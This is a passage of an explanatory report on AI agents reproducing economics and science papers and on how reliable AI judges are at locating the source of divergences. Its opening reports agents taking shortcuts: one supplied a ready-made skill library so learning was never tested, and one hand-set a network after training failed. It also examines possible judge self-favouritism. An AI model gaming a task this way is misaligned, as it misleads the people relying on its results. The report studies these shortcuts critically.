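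Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the 68 tasks from scientific fields it hadn't trained on. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than that of Codex working alone. It beat both models on 73% of the tasks in its training set, but having trained on those tasks gave it an advantage.

The stronger models still took shortcuts like those in the table rebuilds. One paper tests whether an agent can learn skills through exploration and then use them on new crafting tasks. Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library of skills, including some that solved the target tasks, so it never tested whether the agent could learn them. Faraday ran the learning phase. In another task, when training failed, the coding agent that Faraday was directing set up the network by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. The researchers picked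 these examples from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest, so the examples don't show how often such shortcuts occur.

The scores are less certain than the cell-by-cell results for tables because they come from a judge model. Falck and colleagues used the same kind of judge to train Faraday and to compare it with the others, so Faraday may have learned what this judge scores highly as well as how to replicate research. Tests with human experts only partly resolve this doubt. The judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.19 with the experts' (1 means identical order), while two experts agreed with each other only somewhat more, at 0.30. These tasks were unusually contentious, though, because the researchers chose the ones on which their judge and a simpler judge differed most.

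In a separate comparison, experts preferred Faraday to both competitors in 29 of 41 cases. But the researchers included only cases where the judge already saw a large advantage for Faraday, so the result can't show that people would prefer Faraday on average.

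## How reliable the explanations are and what may be reported

A mismatch between two tables is easy to measure, but finding its cause takes interpretation. In the system that Kohler and colleagues built, GPT-5.4 identifies each divergence between the agent's code and the authors' code, labels its type and severity, and attributes it to missing data, the paper, the extraction or the agent. It attributes more divergences to the paper than to any other source. Publishing those attributions means criticising particular authors, so it matters how often they are correct.

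### What people confirmed by hand

Members of the research team reviewed all 53 divergences from six tables in four short papers. For each one, a reviewer decided whether the difference was meaningful and, if so, whether GPT-5.4 had labelled it correctly.

| Judgement | Confirmed | Unsure | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The difference is meaningful | 49 of 53 (92%) | 2 | 2 |
| Its type is right (for example, wrong sample) | 47 of 49 (96%) | 1 | 1 |
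| Its severity is right | 42 of 49 (86%) | 7 | 0 |
| Its source is right | 33 of 49 (67%) | 10 | 6 |

Reviewers rejected only six of the source labels and were unsure about ten. The 67% accuracy is a cautious figure, because it would rise to 88% if all ten unsure labels were correct. But GPT-5.4 had attributed eight of those ten cases to the paper. Reviewers confirmed 11 of the 13 labels that gave the agent as the source, and only 19 of the 29 that gave the paper. Labels that give the paper as the source are therefore among the less certain, and they are the ones that could embarrass an author.

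A third researcher independently reviewed 27 of the same divergences. Both reviewers considered all 27 meaningful, and they agreed on the type of 26. They gave the same verdict on the source label in only 13 cases (48%), mostly because one of them chose "unsure" more often. Cohen's kappa for these verdicts, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was −0.05. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most answers fall into one category, but a measure less sensitive to this was still only 0.33.

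The team chose the four papers deliberately, and longer papers may be harder to trace. None of the 53 cases involved missing data, so the audit didn't test that label. The reviewers judged existing labels, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had chosen a source themselves. Because they looked only at differences that GPT-5.4 had flagged, the 92% doesn't measure how many GPT-5.4 missed.

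### Why a difference is easier to find than its source

Finding a divergence means comparing two programs, whose steps are explicit. If the paper's script clusters the standard errors by school and the agent's script doesn't, a reviewer can point to the line that the agent's script is missing.

Finding the source takes up to three more comparisons: the original code with the paper, the paper with the methods summary, and the summary with the agent's code. If each comparison were right 90% of the time and the mistakes were independent, all three would be right about 73% of the time. Each comparison also involves prose, which can imply something without stating it.

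Suppose the breakfast paper never uses the word "clustering" but says that "inference accounts for the assignment of breakfasts to whole schools", and the summary repeats this sentence. Many economists would read it as an instruction to cluster by school. Two judge models that agree on what the agent's code does could then disagree about why the clustering is missing. One that reads the sentence as these economists do will attribute the omission to the agent, while one that requires an explicit instruction will attribute it to the paper.

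Kohler and colleagues give the judge classification rules that are meant to settle such cases. The judge may report a contradiction only if both documents address the same point and differ. If the first document specifies a detail and the second doesn't mention it, the judge must call it an omission. These rules prevent some unfair accusations, but the judge still has to decide whether a vague sentence counts as mentioning the detail.

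A divergence can also come from two sources at once. In the immigration study discussed earlier, an agent that treats the unexplained code 999,996 as a real income is working from an incomplete description, but a careful analyst would have noticed the strange value. Under the rules, an agent isn't at fault for how it handles a detail that the summary doesn't mention. This is reasonable for testing whether the agent followed instructions, but some careless choices then count against the paper.

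### One mediation routine with two explanations

One of the tables in the sample shows how unstable the source labels can be. It comes from the mediation study described earlier (on effects that pass through an intermediate variable), where every agent replaced the authors' R routine with something simpler. GPT-5.4 explained these replacements as follows:

| Agent | What it used instead | Source | Severity |
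|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Difference between two simple effects | Agent contradicted the summary | Critical |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | Difference between two treatment coefficients | Omitted from the paper | Medium |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | Product of regression coefficients | Omitted from the paper | Critical |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | One pooled regression | Omitted from the paper | Critical |
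| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Differences in averages, by round | Omitted from the paper | Critical |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 | Difference in averages, with a bootstrap | Omitted from the paper | Critical |
| mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5 | Two ordinary regressions | Omitted from the paper | Critical |

The first two agents made almost the same substitution, but the judge treated one as a critical error by the agent and the other as a medium-sized gap in the paper. All seven agents had the same summary of the paper. Either it named the mediation routine and the other six agents ignored it too, or it didn't and Claude Code can't have contradicted it on that point.

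Part of the inconsistency may come from how the judge groups details. Its description of Claude Code's divergence also mentions missing control variables and two-sided p-values where the authors used one-sided ones. The summary may have specified only some of these details, in which case a single label can't be right for all of them. It would be better to record the estimator, the controls and the type of p-value as three separate divergences.

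One table isn't enough to tell whether the GPT model favoured GPT agents when it assigned fault. It judged Claude to be at fault and the GPT agents not to be, but it also cleared both GLM-5 agents. In a separate entry for the same table, it attributed swapped columns to Codex with GPT-5.4.

### Changing the judge model

Kohler and colleagues tested for favouritism by having Claude Opus 4.6 repeat the source checks on 334 divergences from nine papers. The divergences, documents, classification rules and decisions about missing data stayed the same. The table shows the share of divergences that each judge attributed to the agent, with the two GLM-5 pairings combined.

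| Who produced the code | Divergences | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 203 | 32.5% | 45.3% |
| GLM-5 | 87 | 37.9% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44 | 22.7% | 20.5% |
| All | 334 | 32.6% | 44.6% |

Claude attributed 12 percentage points more of the divergences to the agent than GPT-5.4 did, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.6 to 19.7 points. The judges disagreed more often than this difference alone would indicate, because some disagreements cancelled out. Claude attributed about 57 divergences to the agent that GPT-5.4 attributed to something else, and GPT-5.4 attributed about 17 to the agent that Claude did not. The judges agreed on the broad source of 63.5% of the divergences.

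If GPT-5.4 had been biased in favour of GPT models, switching to Claude should have raised their share of agent errors more than it raised the share for other models. The share rose by 12.8 points for GPT models and 10.7 points for all other models together. The difference of 2.1 points is not clearly different from zero, with an uncertainty range of −8.8 to 14.1. The share for GLM-5 alone rose by about 17 points, which also doesn't suggest that GPT-5.4 favoured GPT models.

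Claude's treatment of its own code is a little more suspicious, because that is the only group whose share fell. But it fell by only one divergence out of 44, and the share for OpenCode with GPT-5.4, another strong agent, rose by only two out of 50. Strong agents may produce fewer borderline cases.

The choice of judge affects the totals more than the broad pattern. With either judge, Claude Code and OpenCode with GPT-5.4 have the lowest shares of agent errors, and mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 has the highest. Because the totals depend on the judge, a statement such as "a third of the divergences are the agent's fault" should always name the judge used.

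### Why other error-checking tests give such different scores

Other researchers have tested how well models find known errors. The models found anywhere from under half to nearly all of them.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code, nearly all from artificial intelligence research. They found them in complaints on GitHub and in reports by people who had tried to reproduce the papers. They gave 22 models each paper and its code and asked for a list of mismatches. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 (46.7%).

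This 46.7% is consistent with the 92% from the human audit because it measures recall, the share of real problems that a model finds, while the 92% measures precision, the share of a model's reports that are right. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the models' reports for 20 papers by hand, they also found high precision and low recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in about 95% of its reports but found only 41% of the 129 mismatches that the researchers and models had together identified. GPT-5 was right in 88% of its reports and found 51% of the mismatches.

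The models had the most trouble with details that are in the code but missing from the paper, because they have to decide which of thousands of lines of code the paper should have mentioned. Finding a step that the code lacks is easier, since a model can check the code for each step in the paper. Rebuilding the tables first makes the details missing from the paper easier to find, because the judge can start from the numbers that don't match. If only the standard errors in column (2) differ, it can ignore most of the package.

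Newer systems do better. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4 working alone found 58.7% of the same 92 mismatches. They then divided the work between agents that start from the paper and agents that start from the code.

| System using GPT-5.4 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| Separate agents, simple version | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Separate agents that check vague claims and filter out trivia | 80.4% | 93.7% |

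The simple version raised many false alarms. Some were about trivial code. Others arose when an agent read a general sentence in the paper as a specific instruction, then reported a contradiction because the code did something else that the sentence also allowed. In the full system, a second agent checks whether the paper supports the specific reading. This check would be just as useful for source labels.

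The highest score comes from CRED, a benchmark for finding errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report that the best models found five in six errors in February 2026, and that a model they call Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in July. Better models probably explain much of the gap between the 99% and the 46.7%, but the tests also differ. The 99% comes from cases with one error each, all of types the benchmark defines in advance. Models find a smaller share of the errors when a paper contains several.

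Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so the false-alarm rate that goes with the 99% is unknown. They also found that the models' confidence scores are too unreliable to use in deciding which findings a person can skip.

A false-alarm rate is essential, because a model that reports an error everywhere has perfect recall. Zhaohe Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, shows how much recall and the false-alarm rate depend on the instructions. In one experiment, a model checked short scientific programs, each written for one step of a larger problem. When the prompt presented the whole problem as the task, the model flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs but also 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because a program didn't solve the whole problem. When the prompt named the single step, the rates for the same programs fell to 72.8%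 and 36.0%.

The same study suggests that some errors are hard to find because nobody specified the right behaviour. In a test on general-purpose code, three groups of models missed the fault in 57 of 110 faulty programs on every reading. Two models that reviewed these 57 cases judged that in 44 of them the written specification didn't determine the correct answer. That judgement is uncertain because one of the two reviewers was the AI agent that had run the research. But it matches the problem with underspecified papers, which give a checker no instruction to compare the code with.

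Models may need even more guidance when there is no code to run. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes the economist Alexis Akira Toda, who tested models on four theory papers with known errors. ChatGPT Pro sometimes produced counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model found a true error without substantial human help.

### What authors can add

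Authors can often answer questions that can't be resolved from the paper or code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of 36 papers that STAI-X 2026 had accepted but not yet published. Each paper's authors first filled in a checklist with one row per table or figure. Each row gave the command to run, the expected output and running time, the acceptable difference, and whether the submitted files could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all.

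An agent used the checklist to examine and run the code, and it drafted a request if something needed explaining or fixing. A person had to approve each request before the authors received it. The agent then checked their reply or new code, and a person decided whether to close the issue.

| Initial check of 133 results | No request warranted | Request warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful | 68 | 17 |
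| Successful | 45 | 3 |

Four out of five unsuccessful checks gave no reason to contact the authors. For example, a check can fail because privacy rules restrict the data or the full experiment takes too long to run. Three results needed clarification or repair even though the check had succeeded. An audit that treated every failed run as a fault would have contacted many authors unnecessarily and still missed these three. The agent made these judgements under the conference's rules, so they might differ at another venue.

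After human review, the audit raised 20 issues about ten papers, including missing code, crashes and conflicts between code and text. All 20 were eventually closed, but some of the results still had not been fully reproduced. An issue counted as closed when the reviewers accepted the response to it, which might be a clarification of what the files were meant to reproduce.

Dong and colleagues also describe a mistake by another project, the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions initiative. Its organisers had to withdraw a claim that a paper's result was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Unit errors were also common in the table rebuilds, so it is worth checking for them before contacting anyone.

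Authors' explanations can mislead a model too. In a test of an assistant that reviews the NeurIPS conference checklist, rewriting the authors' explanations led to more favourable evaluations even though the manuscripts hadn't changed. An author's reply should therefore point to a line, a file or a new run that someone can check.

### Checks before publishing a finding

These results suggest five checks before anyone publishes a claim about a particular paper:

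1. **Repeat the run.** Run the same agent at least twice more, and a different agent once. If the difference appears only once, it's probably a choice that the agent happened to make.
2. **Test the explanation.** Change only the disputed line in the agent's code and run it again. Suppose the agent clustered by school and got a standard error of 0.90, while the paper reports 0.75. If clustering by classroom gives exactly 0.75, the clustering explains the discrepancy. If it gives 0.82, something else differs as well.
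3. **Use a second judge.** Choose a model from another developer and don't show it the first model's answer. If they disagree about the source, leave the source open until a person has looked. At the rate of agreement that Kohler and colleagues found, this would affect a little over a third of the divergences.
4. **Read the cited lines.** A person should open the original script, the agent's script and the relevant page of the paper, then search the table notes, appendices and README for the detail. The README doesn't change whether the article omits something, but it does change whether the authors disclosed it.
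5. **Ask the authors.** Send them both numbers and the lines of code, with a neutral question such as "Which variable did you use for clustering in column (2)?" Give them time to reply before publication, and check the answer against the files.

The second check is the most informative because it replaces an opinion about the cause with an experiment. For a regression, it often takes only seconds. It can't show who was responsible, but many reports don't need to assign responsibility.

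The wording should then go no further than the evidence. For the breakfast study, it might look like this:

| What the checks found | What a report can state |
|---|---|
| One run out of three differs | "One of three runs gave a different standard error. We have not established why." |
| The code contains a detail that the article omits | "The article does not state how the standard errors are clustered. The deposited code clusters them by school." |
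| The article and the code conflict | "The article describes clustering by school, but the deposited code clusters by classroom." |
| The conflict affects the result | "Clustering by school raises the standard error from 0.75 to 0.90 and the p-value from just under 0.05 to about 0.095." |
| A data file is missing | "The package lacks the income file, so we could not check column (2)." |
| The checks found no problem | "All eight results matched. We did not check how the authors cleaned the data." |

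An omission in the text doesn't show that a result is wrong. Kohler and colleagues call this category "original error", but they explain that it doesn't imply the findings are wrong. One of the papers they examined, for example, doesn't disclose that 200 stands for Democrats in the party variable. An agent that guesses 100 gets different results, even though the published table can be correct. "Undocumented detail" would be a fairer name for most such cases.

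Even a direct contradiction between a paper and its code doesn't show which version is right. The authors may have updated the code after writing the text, or simplified the description. Baumgärtner and Gurevych list both as common harmless causes, along with different people writing the paper and the code. To claim that the breakfast result is wrong, a critic would also have to argue that clustering by school is the right method for this study. That argument would be strong because whole schools received the breakfasts, but it rests on the study's design, not on the mismatch.

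Nobody could take all these steps for each of the 3,460 economics articles flagged by the large rerun described earlier. A project of that size could instead check a random sample by hand and publish the share it confirmed alongside the total. If it checked 100 findings and confirmed about two-thirds, the margin of error would be roughly nine percentage points either way. That is precise enough for a statement about the whole list, but naming an individual paper would still require checking that paper.
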